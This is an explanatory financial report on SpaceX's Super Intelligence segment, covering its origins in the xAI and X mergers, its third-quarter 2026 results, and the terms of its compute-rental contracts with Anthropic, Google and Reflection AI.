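# SpaceX's Super Intelligence segment and its $7.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026

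## What is the Super Intelligence segment, and how did a rocket company come to own it?

Super Intelligence (SI) is one of the three reporting segments of SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002 and still runs. The segment rents computing capacity to other AI companies and includes the Grok family of AI models, the social network X and the coding tool Cursor. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $7.56 billion, more than that of SpaceX's rocket and satellite-internet businesses combined (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). SpaceX ran none of these AI businesses a year earlier.

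A reporting segment is a part of a business whose revenue and profit a company shows separately in its accounts. Super Intelligence is a segment of SpaceX, not a separate company, so investors can only buy shares in SpaceX as a whole. SpaceX's overall results combine the profits of Starlink, its satellite internet service, with the cost of AI chips.

### xAI, X and the merger

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to develop AI models that would compete with those of OpenAI and Google. Its main product is Grok, a large language model, which is a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can answer questions or write prose and code. xAI also built its own data centers, starting with Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. This became important because xAI could rent the chips it owned to other companies.

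Musk already owned X, formerly Twitter, when xAI acquired X's parent company, X Holdings, effective 28 March 2025. SpaceX then acquired xAI, along with X, effective 2 February 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus filed on 3 June 2026, before the company sold shares to the public.

Musk controlled all the companies involved. When two businesses under the same control merge, the buyer restates its past results as if it had always owned the other business. SpaceX did so for every period in the prospectus, so its "AI segment" for 2025 describes businesses it did not yet own that year. The merger itself does not inflate SpaceX's growth from 2025 to 2026, because the figures for both years include xAI and X. SpaceX bought Cursor, by contrast, from outside Musk's group, and cited the purchase as one cause of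 the segment's growth.

### The accounts of a firm that rents out chips

The prospectus gives several measures for each segment. For a business that buys chips and rents them out, one measure can look strong while another looks weak. A small invented example shows why.

Suppose a company buys $100 million of AI chips on 1 January and expects them to last five years. A customer pays $40 million a year to use them. Electricity, staff and repairs cost the company $10 million a year.

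- Revenue is what the customer pays: $40 million.
- Capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power plants. Here it is $100 million in the first year and nothing in the second, unless the company buys more.
- Depreciation is the yearly share of that cost which the company charges against profit. Over five years it comes to $20 million a year.
- Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs: 40 − 10 = $30 million.
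- Operating income subtracts depreciation too, though not interest or tax: 40 − 10 − 20 = $10 million.

Meanwhile, the company's bank balance fell by $70 million in the first year (40 − 10 − 100). A $30 million profit, a $10 million profit and a $70 million cash outflow are all correct figures for that year.

Of these measures, adjusted EBITDA makes a chip owner look the most profitable, because it leaves out most of the cost of the chips the company rents out. Operating income includes that cost, but it depends on a guess about how long the chips will stay useful. If they earn money for only three years, depreciation rises to about $33 million a year and the $10 million operating profit becomes a loss of about $3 million, while adjusted EBITDA stays at $30 million.

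Backlog is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. If the customer in the example signed for three years, the contract is worth $120 million, and $80 million is still backlog after the first year. The more easily the customer can leave, the less certain that $80 million is. An annualized revenue run rate is revenue from a short period scaled up to a full year. If the company adds chips late in the year and takes in $5 million in December, its run rate is $60 million (5 × 12), although its revenue for the whole year is only about $42 million.

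SpaceX calls a contract like the one in the example a cloud services agreement. It measures its capacity for these contracts in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Large AI data centers now approach or exceed one gigawatt. SpaceX's measure, nameplate compute, is the electrical power that all the installed chips would draw at their rated level. It shows how much equipment is installed, but not how much of that equipment customers are paying for or how much computing the chips do per watt, which varies between chip generations.

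### The segment in the IPO prospectus

The June 2026 prospectus divided SpaceX into three segments. The Space segment launches satellites, cargo and astronauts on Falcon rockets and Dragon spacecraft, and is developing the much larger Starship. Connectivity is mostly Starlink, which had about 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026. The AI segment was the former xAI, including X. The segments' 2025 results, in millions of dollars, were as follows (the capex total is the sum of the three segments).

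| Segment | Revenue | Operating income | Adjusted EBITDA | Capex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 4,086 | −657 | 653 | 3,832 |
| Connectivity | 11,387 | 4,423 | 7,168 | 4,178 |
| AI | 3,201 | −6,355 | −1,237 | 12,727 |
| SpaceX as a whole | 18,674 | −2,589 | 6,584 | 20,737 |

The AI segment accounted for 17% of revenue and 61% of capital expenditure. The other two segments made a combined operating profit of about $3.8 billion ($4,423 million − $657 million), but the AI segment's losses left SpaceX with an operating loss of $2.6 billion. Tunguz (2026), who analyzed the first public version of the prospectus, put the segment's operating margin at −199%, meaning it lost about two dollars for every dollar of sales. He described those sales as advertising on X, subscriptions and computing infrastructure.

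The losses were also growing quickly. In 2024, the operating loss had been $1.6 billion and adjusted EBITDA had been positive, at about $300 million, according to Benzinga, a financial news outlet, which cited the company's fact sheet for investors. SpaceX told investors to expect several years of investment before the segment became profitable. It also said it had installed more than one gigawatt of nameplate compute.

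About $5.1 billion of the 2025 operating loss (6,355 − 1,237) consists of depreciation and the other costs that adjusted EBITDA leaves out. Most of the year's $12.7 billion of capex had probably not yet been counted against profit, since depreciation spreads it over the following years. Capex then sped up. In the first three months of 2026 the segment spent another $7.7 billion, against revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.5 billion. Third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion was about nine times the first quarter's, so anyone who read the prospectus in June saw a far smaller business than the one SpaceX described in October.

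In its prospectus, SpaceX explained its move into AI mainly in terms of electricity. AI data centers need a great deal of it, and by the company's figures American power generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. Solar panels in space can collect more than five times as much energy for their area as panels on the ground, because sunlight there is almost continuous and doesn't pass through the atmosphere. SpaceX therefore proposed to put data centers in orbit. Its factories would build the computing satellites, perhaps millions of them, its rockets would launch them, Starlink would carry their output to users on Earth, and xAI would supply the AI.

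SpaceX's second, more ordinary stated reason was that the social network X gives Grok fresh data and a large audience. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features.

The orbital argument is a forecast and has little to do with 2026 revenue. SpaceX expected to begin deploying computing satellites in 2028 at the earliest, so all the computing rent in the third quarter came from machines on the ground, and owning rockets did not directly help earn it.

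Owning Starlink may have helped more, in a way the prospectus did not stress. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) described Starlink as the cash machine behind everything else at the company, even though SpaceX had told investors that most of its value would come from AI. The 2025 figures only partly support that description. Connectivity's adjusted EBITDA of $7.2 billion would have covered a little over half of the AI segment's capex, and Connectivity had $4.2 billion of capex of its own, so SpaceX also needed outside money.

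Some of the money came from the stock market. SpaceX's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 under the symbol SPCX. The company offered 555,555,555 new shares at $135 each (Axios, *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, 2026), or about $75 billion before fees. The final proceeds could be higher, because the banks that managed the sale also had an option on 83 million more shares. Public shareholders got little say over how SpaceX would spend the money because, by the prospectus's estimate, Musk would keep about 82% of the votes.

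### From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence

The new name came from an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order binds federal departments and agencies, not private companies, but Musk adopted the term anyway. In the reports cited here, the closest he came to giving a reason was a post on X, "No more AI. SI, it's better," which Open Magazine quoted in *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Will Become SpaceXSI After Trump’s AI Renaming Order* (2026). When a user asked on 4 October whether SpaceXAI, as the company then called its AI unit, would become SpaceXSI, Musk said it would. He gave no date or further explanation, as Reuters noted in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

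SpaceXSI is the unit's fourth name since February, according to Lange (2026) in *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*. SpaceX changed the segment's name in its accounts separately, on 20 October, when it reported its third-quarter results. In that filing, SpaceX identified Super Intelligence as the new name of its former Artificial Intelligence segment, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

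"Superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). A reader who knows this older meaning could easily take the new name as an announcement that such an intellect exists. Trump justified the name much more loosely, saying, "It's not artificial, it's super." For now, the order does not change the legal definitions of AI, as Dickey, a lawyer, pointed out in *AI by any other name?*.

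SpaceX uses the term in the same loose way. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the third quarter, refers to "SI products, services, and compute infrastructure", with "SI" in place of "AI". The name is a label, not a claim about what Grok can do. Such a claim would fit the segment poorly anyway, since much of what it sells is not the intelligence of its own models. Anthropic, which makes the rival Claude models, pays for computing capacity, and advertisers pay for space on X.

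In its June prospectus, SpaceX defined the segment as "our AI compute, Grok, and X". The AI compute consists of data centers, chiefly Colossus in Memphis and Colossus II, which is partly in Memphis and partly in Southaven, Mississippi. Grok earns money from consumer subscriptions, versions for businesses and governments, and developers who pay to build it into their software. X sells advertising and subscriptions. By the third quarter, the segment also included Cursor, which programmers use to write code with AI.

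SpaceX does not report revenue for each of these separately. It splits the segment's revenue into two lines, advertising and "solutions and infrastructure." The second line combines all revenue other than advertising, including Grok and Cursor subscriptions and Anthropic's payments for computing capacity.

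## What did SpaceX report for the third quarter of 2026?

SpaceX published its results for July to September 2026 on 20 October, just after the stock market closed. Revenue was $14.58 billion, 161% more than a year earlier, and the Super Intelligence segment brought in slightly over half of it. The company made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, after a small operating loss in the second quarter. The results by segment, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

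| Segment | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Operating income, Q3 2026 | Revenue, Q2 2026 | Operating income, Q2 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Intelligence | 7,560 | 431 | 2,561 | −1,257 |
| Connectivity | 5,248 | 2,367 | 4,291 | 1,656 |
| Space | 1,767 | −7 | 962 | −542 |
| SpaceX as a whole | 14,575 | 2,791 | 7,814 | −143 |

The second-quarter columns come from the results release that SpaceX (2026) issued in August.

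SI generated 52% of SpaceX's revenue (7,560 ÷ 14,575) but only about 15% of its operating income (431 ÷ 2,791). Connectivity generated 85% of operating income.

SI accounted for most of the improvement in profit. SpaceX's operating income rose by $2.93 billion between the two quarters, and $1.69 billion of that came from SI's move from a loss to a profit. Connectivity added $0.71 billion and Space $0.54 billion. The gain in Space may not last, because the segment's revenue seems to vary widely from quarter to quarter. It nearly doubled in a quarter but was only 6% higher than a year earlier, as Gerut reported. The number of launches doesn't explain the jump, since SpaceX flew 12 missions for customers, according to EconoTimes, compared with 10 in the second quarter.

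These figures all come from SpaceX, which marked the accounts in its quarterly report as unaudited. That is normal, because American public companies need a full audit only once a year, and an outside accountant gives the quarterly accounts a lighter review. Press coverage doesn't independently confirm the $7.56 billion, because reporters took it from SpaceX's release or filing. Analyses of data-center economics that start from that number don't confirm it either.

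### Super Intelligence revenue by quarter

SI revenue changed little for more than a year, then began rising sharply in the spring of 2026. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | SI revenue | SpaceX revenue | SI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 728 | 4,067 | 18% |
| Q2 2025 | 737 | 4,071 | 18% |
| Q3 2025 | 813 | 5,576 | 15% |
| Q4 2025 | 923 | 4,960 | 19% |
| Q1 2026 | 818 | 4,694 | 17% |
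| Q2 2026 | 2,561 | 7,814 | 33% |
| Q3 2026 | 7,560 | 14,575 | 52% |

The third-quarter figures for 2025 come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $4.4 Billion Profit After a Year-Earlier Loss* (2026). The first- and fourth-quarter figures for that year were calculated by subtraction from SpaceX's half-year and full-year totals. For example, fourth-quarter SI revenue is 3,201 − 1,465 − 813 = 923.

The segment's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly three times its second-quarter revenue ($7,560 million ÷ $2,561 million) and about 9.3 times its revenue a year earlier ($7,560 million ÷ $813 million). The yearly increase was therefore about 830%, consistent with the figure of more than 800% in *SpaceX’s AI segment now drives more than half its revenue* (Rogers, 2026).

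Neither multiple is a good guide to how fast an established business was growing. As late as the first quarter of 2026, SI revenue was about the same as in the third quarter of 2025. It rose when SpaceX began renting out computing capacity on a large scale. In August, SpaceX attributed the second-quarter jump primarily to new cloud services agreements. In October, it again listed these agreements first, followed by the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok.

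Cursor also makes it harder to compare the third quarter with earlier ones. SpaceX agreed in the second quarter to buy Cursor for $60 billion and expected to complete the deal in the third. Unlike revenue from xAI and X, Cursor's revenue is therefore included in the $7.56 billion but not in the figures for earlier quarters.

Revenue from the rest of SpaceX grew 47% in a year, from $4.76 billion to $7.02 billion, a much slower rate than SI's. SI accounted for three-quarters of the company's total increase ($6.747 billion of $8.999 billion).

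### How the results compared with forecasts

SI's revenue beat analysts' forecast of $6.47 billion by $1.09 billion, or 17%. Gerut cited that forecast, a consensus figure from Visible Alpha, which collects analysts' estimates. Connectivity beat its forecast of $4.92 billion by about $0.33 billion, and Space beat its forecast of $1.46 billion by about $0.31 billion. SI accounted for a little over 60% of the amount by which SpaceX's total revenue exceeded the forecast.

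Analysts had expected most of SI's growth, however. They forecast revenue of $6.47 billion, two and a half times its second-quarter level, which accounted for about $3.9 billion of the actual $5.0 billion increase. They also expected SI to make up half of SpaceX's revenue (6.47 ÷ 12.86), so their forecasts already reflected the company's shift, by sales, from a mostly satellite business to a mostly AI one.

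SpaceX's company-wide revenue of $14.58 billion was well above forecasts, which varied a little between reports. Gerut's figure was $12.86 billion. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters story, used $12.72 billion from LSEG, another data provider. According to S&P Global (2026), the Visible Alpha consensus was $13 billion in August, after analysts raised it by 4.8% in response to the second-quarter results.

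Operating income was also higher than expected, at $2.79 billion against $2.33 billion. But Starlink added 1.6 million consumer subscribers, fewer than the 2.29 million analysts had predicted. Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, therefore overstated the results when he said that SpaceX "beat across all metrics" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *SpaceX turns a profit after a string of losses*).

### Why net income was higher than operating income

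SpaceX's net income was $1.6 billion higher than its operating income. Net income is what remains after interest, tax and gains or losses outside the main business, and it is usually lower than operating income because most companies pay both interest and tax. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $4.4 Billion Profit as Revenue Jumps 161%* (2026) listed most of the items that made up the difference. Here they are beside the second quarter's, in millions of dollars.

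| Item | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating income | −143 | 2,791 |
| Interest income | 340 | 873 |
| Interest expense | −629 | about −675 |
| Other income | −86 | 1,025 |
| Income tax | −23 | +390 |
| Net income | −541 | 4,404 |

The third-quarter interest expense is an estimate, calculated as the amount needed to make the lines add up: 2,791 + 873 + 1,025 + 390 − 4,404 = 675. It is close to the second quarter's figure, which suggests that the list has no large omissions.

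Interest income rose to about four times the first quarter's $213 million because SpaceX held the money it raised in June from the start of the third quarter. Its share sale raised about $85.7 billion, after fees and including the banks' optional shares, and it borrowed another $25 billion by selling bonds later that month. Interest income will probably shrink as SpaceX spends the money. Cash fell from $93.5 billion at the end of June to $51.3 billion at the end of September, although some of the difference may have gone into securities that also earn interest.

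EconoTimes did not say what produced the $1.0 billion of "other income." SpaceX reported losses on this line of about $1.9 billion in the first quarter and $86 million in the second, so a gain of this size can't be counted on every quarter.

SpaceX also recorded a tax benefit of $390 million, which is unusual for a company with a pre-tax profit of about $4.0 billion. EconoTimes didn't give a reason, but it may be that SpaceX used past losses to reduce its tax, as companies with large losses often can.

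Without the other income and the tax benefit, net income would have been about $3.0 billion (4,404 − 1,025 − 390, in millions), still nearly double the $1.57 billion that analysts had forecast, according to LSEG. The business therefore did better than expected, but the reported $4.4 billion overstates how well it did. Neither item is included in SI's reported result, because SpaceX measures segment profit before interest, tax and other income.

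### The share price

SpaceX's shares rose after the results. Condon reported a 4.6% gain in after-hours trading on 20 October. Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*, reported a gain of more than 8%, presumably at a different time that evening. The shares gained about 8% in the regular session on 21 October, according to EconoTimes.

SpaceX was worth roughly $2.0 trillion, so an 8% rise in its share price added about $160 billion. This estimate is based on a gift that Musk promised the day before the results, one share for each of the roughly 72 million children in the United States. Gerut valued the gift at $10.5 billion, which implies a price of about $146 a share, and SpaceX had 13.58 billion shares in mid-October.

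Investors had reacted the opposite way in August, when SpaceX also beat revenue forecasts but its shares fell more than 8% in after-hours trading, Axios reported. The shares had closed that day at $125.33, already below the June offer price of $135.

The share price rose in October even though the third-quarter results allowed more shares to be sold, which tends to push the price down. People who owned SpaceX shares before the June sale had agreed not to sell them for a time. The results released about 900 million of those shares from the restriction, more than SpaceX had sold in June, according to Fortune (2026).

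It is hard to tell how much of the gain was due to SI, because investors were responding to several pieces of news at once. Ives singled out Starlink, which he thought was speeding up. On the same evening, Musk said that a merger between SpaceX and Tesla, his electric car company, would be a "good idea" and that committees of independent directors were looking into it.

### Errors in the coverage

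Some of the figures in press reports of the quarter are wrong or easy to misread.

SpaceX's net loss a year earlier was $1.054 billion, according to EconoTimes, and Wheatley also gave $1.1 billion. Gerut gave $5.5 billion, which is probably the difference between the two years' results (4.404 + 1.054 = 5.458) mistaken for the loss.

The $4.4 billion profit was SpaceX's first since it went public, and it ended a run of six quarterly losses that began in early 2025. Wheatley called it the company's "first-ever profit", but SpaceX had net income of $791 million in 2024, between losses of $4.6 billion in 2023 and $4.9 billion in 2025, according to the data provider Stock Analysis' page *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)*. At least one quarter of 2024 must therefore have been profitable. The page's revenue and operating loss for 2025 match those in SpaceX's prospectus, which is some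 reason to trust its 2024 figure.

Gerut's headline described the quarter as SpaceX's first operating profit "as public company", which is correct only with that qualifier. SpaceX had an operating loss of $943 million in the first half of 2025 and $970 million in the second quarter, so it must have made an operating profit of about $27 million in the first quarter of that year, when it was still private.

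The same headline reported that AI revenue had nearly tripled, while the article's first sentence gave a 161% rise in total revenue. The first figure is relative to the previous quarter and the second to the previous year, so together they make it look as if SI grew only slightly faster than the company as a whole. Over the same twelve months, SpaceX's revenue grew to 2.6 times its earlier level and SI's to 9.3 times.

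Reports also give two figures for earnings per share, and both are correct. Most use 35 cents, which is net income per share. Wheatley's figure of 45 cents excludes certain costs, such as the shares SpaceX gives employees as pay. He compared this figure with a forecast of 13 cents.

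## Who rents SpaceX's computers, and on what terms?

SpaceX's known computing customers are three AI developers. Anthropic pays far more than the other two. Google, whose Gemini models compete with Grok, signed a month after Anthropic. Reflection AI, a smaller American company that works on open models, signed after Google.

Outsiders know these contracts mostly from summaries. American companies normally have to file contracts on which their business heavily depends. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recounts that on 29 May 2026 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreements. SpaceX argued that it did not have to file them because either side could end them with 90 days' notice.

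### The agreements

| Buyer | Date | Site or chips | Full monthly fee | Full fee from | Runs to | Notice possible from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, first terms | May 2026 | Colossus and Colossus II | $1.25 billion | July 2026 | May 2029 | about August 2026 |
| Anthropic, revised terms | public by October 2026 | Memphis | about $3.1 billion | December 2026 | 2029 | January and March 2027 |
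| Google | 5 June 2026 | about 110,000 Nvidia chips | $920 million | October 2026 | June 2029 | January 2027 |
| Reflection AI | after the June share sale | apparently Colossus | unknown | unknown | unknown | after three months |
| Not named | July 2026 | unknown | about $1.1 billion on average | unknown | at least six months from October 2026 | unknown |

Anthropic's first terms appear in SpaceX's May prospectus, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Anthropic would pay a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online, then $1.25 billion a month for 35 months. The full-fee months total about $43.8 billion.

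The deal then grew quickly. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Anthropic成SpaceX最大单一客户* (2026). The monthly payment reaches about $3.1 billion in December, two and a half times the original fee. The companies now have two agreements, each with its own date for giving notice.

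On 30 September, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published an intermediate figure, putting the maximum at $84.5 billion in a headline. A later article on the site, 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*, linked to the 30 September article.

The best evidence for Google's terms is a clause from SpaceX's 5 June filing, which a forum user reposted in *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million* (SmokingJoe, 2026). The fee is $920 million a month and covers about 110,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, along with ordinary processors, memory and other parts. That is roughly $8,400 per GPU per month ($920 million ÷ 110,000). Over 33 months the full fee comes to $30.4 billion, in line with the total of about $30 billion in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

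Less is public about Reflection AI's contract. Asianet Newsable reported that it is worth $6.3 billion and that either party can end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

SpaceX didn't name the buyer in the table's last row, or make clear whether there was only one. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) said that in the first weeks of the third quarter it had contracted another $6.7 billion of cloud revenue, for six months starting in October. The trade press has also reported a contract worth $13.3 billion a year. This may be the same business, because $6.7 billion over six months is equivalent to $13.4 billion a year.

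Anthropic is the most likely buyer, though this is a guess based on dates and contract values. A six-month period starting at the beginning of October would end at about the time Anthropic can first leave one of its two agreements. If the contract is worth $13.3 billion a year and runs for three years, it totals about $40 billion. Adding Anthropic's original $43.8 billion gives about $84 billion, which is very close to the total in the September headline. If the guess is right, the last row of the table is part of Anthropic's revised terms, not a separate source of income.

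### How a contract runs

The Google agreement has the clearest timetable.

1. From June to September 2026, SpaceX hands over machines in stages and Google pays a reduced fee.
2. SpaceX has until 30 September to deliver the promised chips. If it misses that date it gets one more month, after which Google may cancel, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.
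3. From October, Google pays a fixed $920 million a month.
4. After 31 December, either company may give 90 days' notice. The earliest such an exit can take effect is about 1 April 2027.
5. If neither company gives notice, the contract runs to the end of June 2029.

Google may have a milder remedy for late delivery, which is to keep the chips that have arrived and pay a proportionally lower fee, according to GMT8 Press' *SpaceX and Google have reached a cloud service agreement* (2026). That outlet is a weak source, since it misstated the monthly fee as $9.2 billion, ten times too high. Reports at the end of October still listed Google among SpaceX's customers.

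The other contracts follow much the same pattern, although SpaceX's descriptions of them have varied. The May prospectus said only that either party could end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice. In a 28 May post on X, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Musk said the lease lasted 180 days and each side had to give 90 days' notice. So neither side could give notice for roughly the first three months, and the contract then had to run for another three. Reflection's terms work the same way. Google's three-month wait begins when the full fee does, so its contract can't end during the initial ramp-up or the first six months at full price.

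As Cape Fear Advisors pointed out, SpaceX's filings since June have been vaguer, describing the agreements as running "a number of months" before anyone can give notice, so Anthropic's prospectus is the better source for the current dates. Either side could have left by early November 2026 under the original terms, but the revised terms move the earliest exits to early April 2027 for one agreement and the end of May for the other.

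Musk wrote of the Anthropic lease, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." A company that expects rents to rise has good reason to want a short lease, because it can take the machines back sooner and rent them out again at a higher price, or use them itself. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, told analysts in August that the economics had improved with each agreement the company signed. That fits Musk's account but doesn't prove it, and a company about to sell shares to the public had an obvious interest in not looking like the weaker party.

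### How much of the money is firm

The Anthropic, Google and Reflection contracts have headline values of $120.5 billion, $30.4 billion and $6.3 billion, or about $157 billion in total. The customers would pay that much only if neither SpaceX nor any customer gave notice for about three years. The firm part of each contract is what the customer would still owe if it gave notice on the first possible day.

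For Google, that is the full fee from October to March, about $5.5 billion (six months at $0.92 billion), plus smaller payments during the ramp-up. This is 18% of the contract's headline value.

The amount Anthropic is committed to paying depends on how the $3.1 billion a month is divided between its two agreements, which is not public. If Anthropic left both as early as possible, it would pay the full fee from December to March, which is $12.4 billion, and then the fee on the remaining agreement for April and May. The total from December on would be between $12.4 billion and $18.6 billion, or 10% to 15% of the $120.5 billion maximum. These estimates assume no penalty for leaving, and none of the published summaries mentions one.

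SpaceX's own totals are closer to these amounts than to the headline values. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from the cloud services agreements it had closed. The original Anthropic contract and the Google contract together had a headline value of about $74 billion, so SpaceX can't have counted them in full.

A rough reconstruction suggests that SpaceX counted only the firm months. Anthropic paid about $1.5 billion in the second quarter. Four months at its full fee, from July to October, add $5 billion, and Google's six firm months add $5.5 billion, for a total of $12 billion. Google's reduced fees during the ramp, along with any smaller contracts, could account for the other $2.1 billion. SpaceX has not confirmed this method in the sources cited here, but it would be the normal one, because American accounting rules generally treat a contract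 as lasting only until the customer can first leave without a substantial penalty.

The agreements had produced $1.6 billion of revenue by the end of June (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If the $14.1 billion includes that money, about $12.5 billion was still to come.

SpaceX's backlog is further evidence of this. Johnsen put the whole company's backlog, including rocket launches and government satellite contracts, at $47.5 billion at the end of June. That is well below the $74 billion headline value of the two largest computing contracts.

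The backlog is more trustworthy than the headline values, but it covers a much shorter period. It could shrink quickly even if no customer leaves, because each month that passes uses up a firm month. Once the waiting period is over, a contract has only about 90 days of firm revenue at any moment, even if it continues for years.

Gerut's report on the third-quarter results gave no new total for contracted sales. The $6.7 billion that SpaceX announced in August only partly updates the earlier total. It covers six months, which is again about as long as the firm part of the other contracts.

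### Dependence on Anthropic

Companies have to tell investors when a single customer accounts for 10% or more of revenue, but they don't always have to name the customer. SpaceX called one such customer "Customer B", which made up 19.5% of its second-quarter revenue, or about $1.52 billion (0.195 × $7,814 million). The Next Web took Customer B to be Anthropic.

Customer B accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.03 billion (0.345 × $14,575 million). Bloomberg, citing an anonymous source, reported on 29 October that the customer was Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment.

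The size of the payments supports identifying Customer B as Anthropic. In the second quarter, Customer B paid $1.52 billion, nearly as much as the $1.6 billion of revenue from all the new cloud agreements, and Anthropic had signed a month before Google. In the third quarter, Google would have owed only $2.76 billion even at its full fee, which it wasn't yet paying. No other known contract is close to $5 billion a quarter.

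Customer B's $5.03 billion also shows that Anthropic had outgrown its first contract before October, because three months at the original fee would have cost $3.75 billion. The other $1.3 billion was probably for extra capacity under the revised terms, although SpaceX's accounts don't itemize the payments.

Anthropic's payments rose by $3.5 billion between the two quarters, while SI's revenue rose by $5.0 billion. Without the increase from Anthropic, the segment's revenue would have grown by about 60% instead of nearly tripling. Anthropic accounted for about two-thirds of SI's third-quarter revenue.

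Only one other customer accounted for more than 10% of SpaceX's revenue in the quarter, according to 杨. That customer provided 16.6%, or about $2.4 billion, and is probably several American government agencies counted together. Google therefore paid less than 10%, or under $1.46 billion. The government was SpaceX's largest customer in 2025, at about a fifth of revenue. It spends more now than it did then, but Anthropic spends twice as much as the government does. Musk expects NASA, once one of SpaceX's most important partners, to provide less than 5% of revenue in 2026.

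SpaceX is likely to become more dependent on Anthropic. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the entire SI segment took in from July to September. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $9.5 billion, Anthropic would provide 49% of the total. The actual share will probably be lower, because Google's full fee began in October and Starlink is growing too.

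### Why rivals rent from each other

SpaceX says its main reason for renting out machines that Grok could use is money. Johnsen told analysts that new computing equipment was earning back its cost in less than a year, and that the rental agreements let SpaceX make money from available capacity. In the May prospectus, SpaceX presented running its own AI and selling others access to selected capacity as complementary uses of its machines.

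Asked in August how much computing power SpaceX would have to keep for itself, Musk guessed that training Grok would take about 10%, with the share falling over time. The rest would go to renting and to inference, which means running finished models for users. If those proportions are right, refusing to rent to Anthropic would leave many machines idle unless Grok gained far more users. Refusing could still slow Anthropic down, but Anthropic would probably look for capacity elsewhere, and SpaceX would lose the rent.

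SpaceX has long sold rocket launches to rivals as well. On the August call, Musk said that it launches satellites for companies that compete with Starlink and charges them the same price as everyone else. He wasn't explaining the computing deals, but in both cases SpaceX sells a rival something scarce and earns money even when customers prefer the rival's product.

The buyers have said little about why they rent from SpaceX. The Straits Times quoted a Google Cloud spokesperson as saying the deal would help the company meet demand. Reflection wanted more capacity to develop "American open intelligence", its term for open models that offer an alternative to large providers' closed systems. Asianet Newsable described SpaceX's customers as companies facing acute shortages of advanced Nvidia chips. A shortage is also the most plausible explanation for Anthropic's deal, given how quickly it expanded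 its order.

A company that rents computers from a competitor risks that the competitor might learn something from its data or want its machines back. Google's agreement addresses the first risk by leaving Google the owner of its content, AI models and related data. It offers much less protection against the second, because SpaceX can also end the agreement with 90 days' notice. When Anthropic signed, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites where Anthropic was renting. If Grok needed far more computing power than Musk expects, the machines Anthropic rents there would be among the nearest available.

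Anthropic has limited this risk by spreading its business to Nscale and Lambda, two neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips). Its contracts with them also make it easier for Anthropic to leave SpaceX.

### What happens if the tenants leave

Investors noticed the risk when Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic. SpaceX's shares closed down 0.9% that day and fell another 1.7% after hours. These moves were small, and the name can't have surprised investors much.

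Musk says SpaceX could easily find other customers. In August, Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JP Morgan, asked him whether SpaceX could keep charging premium prices. Musk replied that memory chips limited the supply of AI computing, and that their output was growing by about 20% a year while demand was growing by 200% or more. At those rates, prices should rise.

Musk gave no source for either number. Anthropic's actions are better evidence for his view. Within months of signing, it agreed to pay two and a half times as much per month and accepted later exit dates. It would have had little reason to do either if it expected cheap computing to become plentiful in early 2027.

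Still, a shortage protects SpaceX only while it lasts, and the known contracts all become easy to leave at about the same time. Google and Anthropic can both leave in early April 2027, and Anthropic's remaining agreement can be over by the end of May. If demand weakened that spring, SpaceX could lose most of its rental income within two months, when new tenants would be hard to find. Even in a good market, SpaceX would have difficulty finding one customer to replace Anthropic, because few companies can spend $37 billion a year on rented computers.

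The short firm period also leaves SpaceX at risk of not recovering all the money it has already spent on the machines. If a machine takes eleven months to earn back its cost, for example, six months of guaranteed rent covers a little over half of it. That risk may be worth taking when rents are rising, but the payback time of "less than one year" is a forecast that depends on tenants staying beyond the date when they can leave.

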